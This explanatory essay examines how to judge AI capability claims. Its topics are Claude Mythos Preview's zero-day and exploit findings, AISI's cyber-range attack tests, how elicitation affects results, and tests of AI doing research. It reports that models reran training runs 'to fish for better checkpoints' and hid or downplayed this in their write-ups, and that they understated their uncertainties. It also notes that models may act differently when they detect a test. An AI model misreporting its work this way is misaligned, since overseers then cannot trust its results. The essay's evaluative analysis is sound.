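On 7 April, Anthropic said it had used the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, "many of them critical, in every major operating system and every major web browser". A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use and that the software's developers do not yet know about. Anthropic also claimed that the model could turn many such flaws into working attacks, called exploits, and that engineers with no security training had used it to obtain exploits overnight.

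In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program and its source code in an isolated environment without internet access and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain a flaw. A final copy checked the reports and filtered out the trivial ones.

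One published example was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an outsider crash a machine over the network. The team ran its scaffold on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for a total of under $20,000, and got several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. A thousand tries would weaken the evidence from a bump in a histogram, but here they affect only the cost, because anyone can confirm a software flaw by testing the program.

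Searching for unknown flaws also reduces the risk of contamination, since a model cannot have read about a flaw that nobody had found. When the team asked the model to attack known Linux flaws instead, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs.

The most striking comparison with an earlier model needs more care. Claude Opus 4.6 turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The model's system card, Anthropic's more detailed report of its tests, puts the number of attempts at 250 and adds that almost every success relied on the same two flaws. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of that part of the card, the rate of full success fell from 72.4% to 4.4% when Anthropic removed those two. Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models on this harder version. The 181 successes are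 therefore good evidence that the model could recognise and use those two flaws, but weak evidence of how it would do with others. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, a protective layer that a real attacker would have to get through.

### Evidence that has to stay secret

More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Carlini and colleagues withheld the details and acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. But they reported that security contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases.

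They also published cryptographic hashes of some of the withheld documents. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Nobody can feasibly work out the file from its hash or produce a different file with the same hash. Once developers have repaired a flaw, Anthropic can publish the document, and anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the document has not changed. The hash works like the sealed envelope that LIGO's physicists opened to learn whether their signal had been planted.

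A hash proves that a document existed, but the document could be wrong or even empty. A company could also publish thousands of hashes and later reveal only the documents that proved correct. Anthropic's public ledger, which had 7,349 entries in November 2026, partly prevents this. In *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic promises never to remove a hash and to mark withdrawn findings as withdrawn, so outsiders can count them. But the commitment dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared there, so anyone who needs to prove a date should keep their own copy.

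### AISI's tests

Anthropic also gave AISI access to the model, and AISI ran its own tests on it. In capture-the-flag tasks, a model has to break into a system to retrieve hidden text. In a cyber range, it has to complete a chain of such steps in a simulated network. The table gives the results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

| Test | Attempts | Token budget per attempt | Result |
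|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level capture-the-flag tasks | 5 per task | 50 million | 73% solved |
| The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network | 10 | 100 million | Completed 3 times, 22 steps on average |
| Cooling Tower, an attack on an industrial control system | | 100 million | Not completed |

No model had completed The Last Ones before, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. But three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A month later, a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts on The Last Ones and three of ten on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, according to AISI results quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). If the two versions were equally good at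 The Last Ones, the newer one would still outperform the older by at least this much about one time in five by chance.

AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It also warned against reading much into the model's first failure on Cooling Tower, because the model got stuck in the office part of the network rather than the industrial part.

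This was a replication by a separate team with separate tasks, although the team depended on Anthropic for access and tested a slightly different claim. According to the system card, such ranges contain familiar weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords. Completing one is evidence that a model can carry out a long attack, but weaker evidence that it can find unknown flaws in carefully audited code. Only the people who maintain that code could confirm such flaws.

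### What the repaired flaws showed

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 partner organisations had used the model to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but its figure is better evidence than Anthropic's own counts because Mozilla's developers had to accept each flaw as real and change their code.

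Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of them. They judged 90.6% to be real but only 62.4% to be high or critical. The model had therefore overrated the severity of about three in ten real flaws, a much higher share than the 89% agreement in April had suggested.

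In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) also objected that developers had patched almost none of the flaws, that something about the data seemed fishy, and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. At that point, developers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic had already said in its own update that most of the reports were recent and that the volunteers who maintain open-source software were overloaded. Some of them had asked Anthropic to slow down.

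Five months later, a public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for 2 November. They include findings by Anthropic's other models.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates reported by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sends them the most serious ones first, so the rate may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates. The confirmed findings also include duplicates and flaws that maintainers have decided not to fix. Only 12% of the reported flaws had a known patch. The share was about the same in May, so the early date of that count was not the main reason it was low. Maintainers' lack of time probably explains much of the low share, and some of the flaws may not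 matter enough to fix.

Even so, 629 patches, in projects that include the Linux kernel and OpenSSL, are hard to explain unless the models find real flaws. The central claim from April has held up. The claim about "every major" operating system and browser is harder for the public to check, because the dashboard covers only open-source software. More organisations can now judge for themselves, since Anthropic extended access to about 150 more in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

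### Finding a flaw and recognising one

Other critics accepted that the flaws were real but doubted that finding them took a special model. One was Stanislav Fort, who founded AISLE, a company with a competing AI system for finding vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small, cheap models the code behind Anthropic's showcase examples. All eight detected a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. They did less well on the OpenBSD flaw, where one model reconstructed the whole problem and another labelled the code secure.

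But Fort had cut out the faulty function, explained where its input came from and asked the models to assess its security. A program that answers "vulnerable" every time would also have scored eight out of eight, much as a program that does nothing scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks. When a reader, Chase Brower, showed one of the models the repaired function, it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then gave both versions to six models, three times each. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty version but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version, and only one model was right every time.

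False alarms matter far more in a large codebase. Suppose 10 of its 10,000 functions are faulty, and a model catches all 10 but also flags 5% of the sound ones. It will produce about 510 reports, 98% of them wrong. If it flags two thirds of the sound functions, as the small models did in Fort's test, it will produce about 6,670. The rate on ordinary code would probably be lower, because the repaired function in the test closely resembled the faulty one and was unusually hard to judge. But a model searching a codebase also has to choose where to look, connect code in different files, check the suspected bugs and discard the false ones. Fort had already chosen the code for the models to examine, and he stated clearly that he had not tested discovery from start to finish.

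AISLE's *System Over Model* came closer. It describes a simple program that scans a whole codebase using small models and no hints. The program detected the same FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests and found new ones that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* adds that AISLE found three more confirmed FreeBSD flaws after Anthropic finished its scan. Anthropic's scan was clearly not exhaustive, and a good scaffold can make weaker models useful. To show that these models match Mythos Preview, someone would have to run both on the same code with the same budget and count the real flaws and false alarms.

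AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well on complete cyber tasks as a Claude model released five months earlier. AISI warned that this result did not predict how soon open-weight models would match Mythos Preview.

The two sides disagree less than The Decoder's headline, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, suggests. Carlini and colleagues had themselves written that Opus 4.6 already found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. They claimed that Mythos's larger advance was in building exploits, and Fort's models only discussed exploits, without trying to make one work.

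### How much elicitation changes a result

A large model's failure depends on the test conditions as heavily as a small model's result does, and the simplest example is the number of attempts. The look-elsewhere formula applies to successes as well as flukes. By that formula, a flaw that a model finds in one run out of 1,000 on average has a 1% chance of turning up in ten runs and a 63% chance in 1,000. An evaluator who tried ten times would almost certainly report that the model could not find the flaw.

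Larger token budgets also help, but unevenly. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual and let them submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The table shows the average gains in percentage points. The two columns overlap, so their gains should not be added.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
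|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

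The software benchmarks gained little from extra tokens because their usual budgets were already large. On HealthBench, a 600-fold increase in the token budget made almost no difference, but a second or third answer raised the score considerably. An evaluator who had varied only the budget would have wrongly concluded that better elicitation could not raise the score.

On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models answer repeatedly raised scores by 25.2 points when they learned whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they did not. The larger gain can overstate what a model offers in practice, since someone with a hard question does not have the answer key. Such feedback is more realistic in cybersecurity, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked. The study also gave credit if any submitted answer was right, and counting only the first or last one lowered most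 scores.

Tools and scaffolds can have larger effects than any of these, as the specialised tools for particle physics calculations did. The material in a task can also affect results unexpectedly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on Anthropic's Firefox test after Anthropic removed the two easiest flaws. Anthropic's researchers suspect that this weaker model had spent its effort on those flaws, which it could recognise but not exploit.

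### Estimating what a test has missed

Evaluators can check whether the score is still rising when the budget runs out. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

growth = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log₁₀(2)

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below 1 counts as a sign that the curve has flattened. If a model scores 60% with 25 million tokens and 63% with 50 million, the growth is 3 ÷ 0.301, or about 10 points, so the 63% is only a lower bound. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models examined were still improving at 50 million tokens.

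Stopping a test too early can hide an ability completely. AISI reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded only failures. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The institute is now trying to define a minimum informative budget, the point at which more tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks, and to predict the results of runs with large budgets from runs with smaller ones.

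A flat curve is reassuring only about the set-up that produced it, so evaluators should also try other scaffolds and read the failed runs to see whether the model misunderstood the task, refused it or ran out of tokens. They can also calculate how high the true success rate could be despite the failures. Ten failures in ten independent attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 26%. After 1,000 failures in 1,000 attempts, the limit is 0.3%, which could still be enough for an attacker who can make thousands of attempts. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and a larger budget does not correct for that.

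Developers' safety policies are often vague about how much elicitation effort is enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one whose developer promises to use prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools but gives no evidence that these would match a determined attacker's efforts.

Bayes' rule shows why a low score is weak evidence of inability when elicitation is poor. Suppose a model that lacks an ability always fails the test, and a model that has it fails half the time because of poor elicitation. A failure then only halves the odds that the model has the ability. If better elicitation reduces that failure rate to 5%, a failure divides the odds by 20.

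Readers of academic papers can seldom tell which case applies. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers that test language models in fields such as medicine and law. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models said whether reasoning was switched on. The typical paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time, although the gap was about a third as large among papers that gave their test dates. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any tests with better models, so they do not know how many conclusions would change.

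### Apple's puzzles and the replies

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which made a negative claim about reasoning models and drew immediate objections. They gave these models, which write out their thinking before they answer, four kinds of puzzle in increasing sizes. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens and made 25 attempts at each size. Beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero, and near that point they began to reason less, although they had tokens left. The researchers concluded that such models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning.

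*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Lawsen says Claude Opus mostly wrote, blamed the design of the experiment. Its strongest point concerns another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river under certain restrictions. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the Apple team marked models as failing when they didn't solve it. This was a plain grading error, but it affects only the larger sizes of one of the four puzzles.

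Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of space. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution takes 82,000, which is more than any of the models could write. But as Lawsen concedes, most models failed with fewer than nine disks. They may have cut their answers short because they expected them to be too long, and one wrote that it was stopping for that reason. Later experiments suggest that length does not fully explain the failures. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) allowed 30,000 tokens, reported no truncated answers, and concluded that the token limit was not the main constraint. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) split the puzzle into smaller parts and still found weaknesses.

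All-or-nothing scoring may account for some of the collapse. A model that gets 99.99% of tokens right and never corrects a mistake would solve 77% of puzzles with 8 disks, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12, even though its accuracy per token stays the same. The same calculation, run in the opposite direction, made gradual progress look like sudden jumps. All-or-nothing scoring does not explain why the models reasoned less on harder puzzles.

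Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and nearly all the answers were correct, though there were only a few trials. Asking for a program changes the task, much as Fort's isolated function did. The program is a standard exercise that a model may remember, and writing it is much easier than listing 32,767 moves without a mistake. But anyone who needed the moves would run the program. Apple's result is reasonable evidence that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at long, exact procedures when they had to write out every step. It is not good evidence that they could not solve the problem with a computer, and we can infer very little from it about current agents, which routinely write and run their own programs.

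## Claims that AI can do AI research: self-reports against blinded tests

AI agents that write and run their own programs now do much of the daily work in the labs that build them. If they could also do the research, each model could help build a better one, and AI might improve much faster. The labs disagree about how much of the research agents can do, and most of the evidence comes from the labs' own records. Outside researchers have begun to check that evidence using problems whose answers the models should not have had access to.

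### What the laboratories report

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Claude models rated the work themselves, and lenient ratings would inflate the 26%. But if the same models and rules were used for February, they would have inflated that figure too, so the increase is more credible than the 26% itself. Outside researchers could check Claude's ratings by judging a random sample of the work without seeing them first. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data, which would make such a check possible.

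In an October securities filing, Anthropic also reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code too, but DeepMind reported in October that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that DeepMind's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders,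 called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. AI may have started to matter more between October and late November, or the index may have been slow to reflect its effect. Still, an interview remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, even when both come from the same company.

### Why more code is not the same as more progress

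Writing code is only part of research. People also decide what to try, wait for experiments to finish and work out what the results mean. If AI speeds up only one part, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

Here f is the share of the time this part used to take, and s is how many times faster it has become. If coding took 40% of the time and AI makes it ten times faster, research as a whole goes 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI cut coding time to zero, research would go only 1.7 times as fast. A laboratory could therefore truthfully report that AI writes all its code while its research moves less than twice as fast as before.

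People's own sense of how much faster they work with AI is not a reliable substitute for measurement. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

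That result applies to the tools of early 2025, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer. In a follow-up that METR published in February 2026, programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Neither figure clearly differed from zero. METR suspected that both figures understated the speedup, because many programmers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Such trials become harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because they require people to do some of their work without it.

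One way around this is to compare two AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned each participant to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot with a single task, and it measured the gain from using a better model, not from having AI at all.

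Surveys of AI lab staff have the same weakness as the programmers' guesses. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found the report's staff survey to be of little use as evidence. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier work had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low, but it relied on other evidence.

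### An outside estimate of Anthropic's pace

METR then spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It reviewed internal test results, including some for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

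The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. If the pace has doubled, AI would account for 80 percentage points of the 100-point increase. The amount of code has increased 45 times, while the pace of research has perhaps doubled.

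The evidence also depends on models that outsiders cannot test. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no lasting change of pace, but the unreleased models rule that out. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so wishful analysis is a less likely explanation.

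Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of data they cannot see, which is better than trusting Anthropic alone, but nobody can recalculate the result. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

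METR's access exposed a misleading public statement that understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's public risk report of August said that the speed-up was significant but had not yet doubled the pace of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, although the company thought its estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. A company may have reasons to understate its progress as well as to exaggerate it to impress investors. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

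### Inventing a method the models had not seen

A laboratory's pace depends on both people and AI, so it cannot show what AI can do alone. Epoch AI tested that by checking whether models could independently invent Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique that people had recently developed, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had not seen the SDPO paper, each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Their task was to find a new technique that would beat a strong existing one.

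*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Sol achieved at most 35% of SDPO's gain, but Sol's method made training much slower. Epoch AI reduced the figure to 15% after comparing scores at similar training times and excluding gains that did not come from the method. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying earlier techniques. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. When their methods did not work, the models repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left them out. This is the look-elsewhere effect on a small scale. If a useless method's score has a standard deviation of one point between runs, the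 best of ten runs will be on average 1.5 points too high, and the best of 20 will be 1.9 points too high. A person therefore had to check every result, which took some of the time an automated researcher is supposed to save.

By the time Epoch AI finished its write-up, newer models had come out that had probably trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO, though it searched the supplied code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique and gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so the models had trouble implementing ideas as well as coming up with them.

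This is good evidence that mid-2026 models could not reliably do such a project alone, but weaker evidence about how they compare with people. SDPO is a published success, while many human projects fail and are never published. Nobody gave a group of human researchers the same 3,000 GPU-hours to see how many would find anything as good.

The choice of human comparison matters a great deal. In an experiment on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic set nine Claude agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model has to train a stronger one. The measure of success is:

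gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct training answers − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60% and the student would reach 80% with correct answers, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap. The agents recovered 97% of the gap within five days, for about $18,000. Two of the researchers had recovered 23% in seven days. But the researchers were tuning four existing methods, while the agents could try any approach and worked for 800 hours in total. Equally capable agents can produce one result that beats a week's tuning and another that falls far short of a published invention.

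### Unpublished questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on the research questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading machine-learning conference but were not yet public, which was another way to keep the answers from the models. For each paper, an agent received the question, six days, $3,000 of credit for Anthropic's models and further credit for running experiments. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, judged the results and rejected both, although the agents had done all the engineering themselves.

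An expert can notice that a paper answers the wrong question or overstates its evidence, which no automatic score would show. But the authors may have preferred their own approach, and a fairer test would mix the agent's paper with human-written ones and hide who wrote each. There were also only two attempts. Both failed, which by the calculation used earlier for failed attacks is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 78%. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) notes that the project's coauthors recorded their own predictions before the runs, so that nobody could later call the outcome obvious.

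Newer models have not met a similar standard on less ambitious work. Epoch AI gave six of them, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its staff. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Sealed worlds with known answers

Particle physicists have built a test that needs neither a secret paper nor an expert to judge each result. Some of them had earlier shown agents carrying out whole analyses of collider data. Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* that the resulting reports typically looked like a junior graduate student's on a cursory expert review. A report that looks professional can still give the wrong mass for a particle. They also acknowledged that these were single demonstrations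 and not a controlled evaluation.

The controlled version combines two of the physicists' techniques, hiding the answer and planting a signal. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a simulated dataset and a task such as measuring the mass of the Higgs boson. The agent may look up published methods on the web and has up to 7.5 hours to write an analysis program. The evaluators then freeze the program and run it offline on datasets the agent has never seen, called sealed worlds. The Higgs mass task has 40 sealed worlds, which vary in the true mass and the behaviour of the detector, and some may contain no Higgs bosons. An agent that relies on remembering the real mass of 125 GeV will be wrong in a world where the mass is 115 GeV.

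The score also depends on whether the program states its uncertainty honestly. Let z be the program's error divided by its stated uncertainty. Leaving out some smaller terms, the calculation is:

penalty = ln(stated uncertainty ÷ expert's uncertainty) + (z² − 1) ÷ 2
score = e^(−2 × penalty)

The evaluators average the penalty over the worlds. A score of 100% means the work is as good as an analysis written by experts. The table applies the formula to some invented cases.

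| Typical error, compared with the expert's | Stated uncertainty, compared with the expert's | Score |
|---|---|---|
| the same | the same | 100% |
| twice as large | twice as large | 25% |
| the same | twice as large | 53% |
| the same | half as large | 20% |
| the same | a third as large | 0.3% |

A program therefore loses more by claiming too much precision than by claiming too little. In the second row, the program's errors are twice as large, as an expert's would be with a quarter of the data.

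Novák and colleagues checked the test itself, which is rare for AI benchmarks, by submitting analyses with deliberate faults. On the Higgs mass task, an analysis that reported a value from memory scored less than 1%, and one that skipped part of the detector calibration scored 4%. They also submitted ten programs that tried to cheat, for example by reading the hidden answers or connecting to the internet.

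Gemini 4 Argon averaged 60% over four tasks, with an uncertainty of 8 points, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 31%. The agents' most common fault was understating their uncertainties. Three sessions of Opus 5.5 with the same prompt and settings scored from 8% to 89%, so a single session could have led to very different conclusions. This variation is also a reason for caution about Epoch AI's test, where each attempt was far more expensive.

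On one task, the calibration of particle jets, six Gemini sessions scored higher than the experts. Their corrections were about as accurate, but their stated uncertainties were half as large. The experts had allowed for errors in the physics simulation that the sealed worlds did not contain. That extra caution might well have been right on real data, so the high scores may be partly an artifact of the benchmark. Novák and colleagues could test this by building new worlds with different simulation software.

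HEP-Ex-Bench tests physics, not AI research, but evaluators could use its method to test some of the skills that both require. For instance, they could plant a known fault in a training dataset and see whether an agent's diagnostic program also finds different faults in many new datasets.

### Few tasks, high costs and short-lived secrets

Epoch AI's test used one invention, Kirgis and colleagues used two questions, and HEP-Ex-Bench has four tasks. These tests are small partly because of cost. At $3,000 per attempt, testing an agent once on each of 100 unpublished questions would cost $300,000 in model fees, not counting the experiments and the authors' time. HEP-Ex-Bench sessions are cheaper, with the best ones on the Higgs mass costing between $14 and $176, but Novák and colleagues needed 99 sessions per task to compare 11 models.

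A small budget also limits what can be concluded from a failure. MINT Research reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC, a reasoning benchmark, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the scaffold stopped discarding the model's earlier reasoning. Nobody knows how much a better scaffold would have helped Sol in Epoch AI's test. Laboratories can also use stronger unreleased models and far more computing power, so their agents may already do research that the public models could not.

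In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks of ability may not reflect how far companies have actually automated their research. They propose also tracking other measures, such as capital's share of research spending. These measures do not require keeping any answers secret, but outsiders would need to see a company's accounts.

Secrecy is the hardest part to maintain. The SDPO paper appeared in January 2026, and by October some leading models had learned its contents. An unpublished paper stops being a fair test soon after its authors publish it, so evaluators have to keep finding new authors who are willing to delay publication. Sealed worlds stay usable longer, because the physicists can generate new ones with different hidden values. But they can do this only because they already know how to measure a Higgs boson's mass, and nobody has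 a comparable way to generate undiscovered training methods.

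## Mathematical results: what a checked proof settles and what it leaves open

Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing the answer beforehand, which gives them more freedom than the physicists who built sealed worlds. AI laboratories can therefore try their models on unsolved problems. In 2026 the models solved many of these, including the Riemann hypothesis, which they solved with a mathematician's guidance. But even when a solution is correct, a claim about what the AI did can be false.

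### Ten problems that others had already solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that records which are open. In October 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then called the problems "previously unsolved", and other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

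Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) reports that Bloom lists a problem as open when he personally doesn't know of a paper that solves it. The correction took a few days at most. Weil posted over a weekend, Fortune (2025) covered the post and Bloom's reply on Monday, and Weil had deleted the post by Wednesday.

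No proof checker would have caught this mistake, because the solutions may all have been correct. The mistake was calling the problems "unsolved", and it took someone who knew the list to notice. Finding ten papers that the keeper of the list had missed is still a useful ability, even if it is not the one Weil announced. Some critics then went too far in dismissing it. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet.

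OpenAI was more careful the next time. When it announced in May 2026 that a model had disproved an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture, it also published supporting remarks from outside mathematicians, including Bloom, according to *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026).

### 4,000 problems and 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore got somewhere with about 9% of them:

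372 ÷ 4,000 = 0.093

Given the total of 4,000 problems, a reasonable guess is that the model makes progress on about one in eleven open problems and fully solves fewer. Someone who didn't know the total might conclude that it can solve most of them. The rate applies only to the problems OpenAI chose. It may also understate what the model can do, since Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

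The number of attempts also affects how many of the results are likely to be wrong, a version of the look-elsewhere effect. If a convincing but faulty proof were accepted for 1% of the problems the model had not solved, about 37 of the 372 results would be false, or a tenth. At 5%, about 190 would be false, or half. OpenAI acknowledged some of this risk in its release notes, warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

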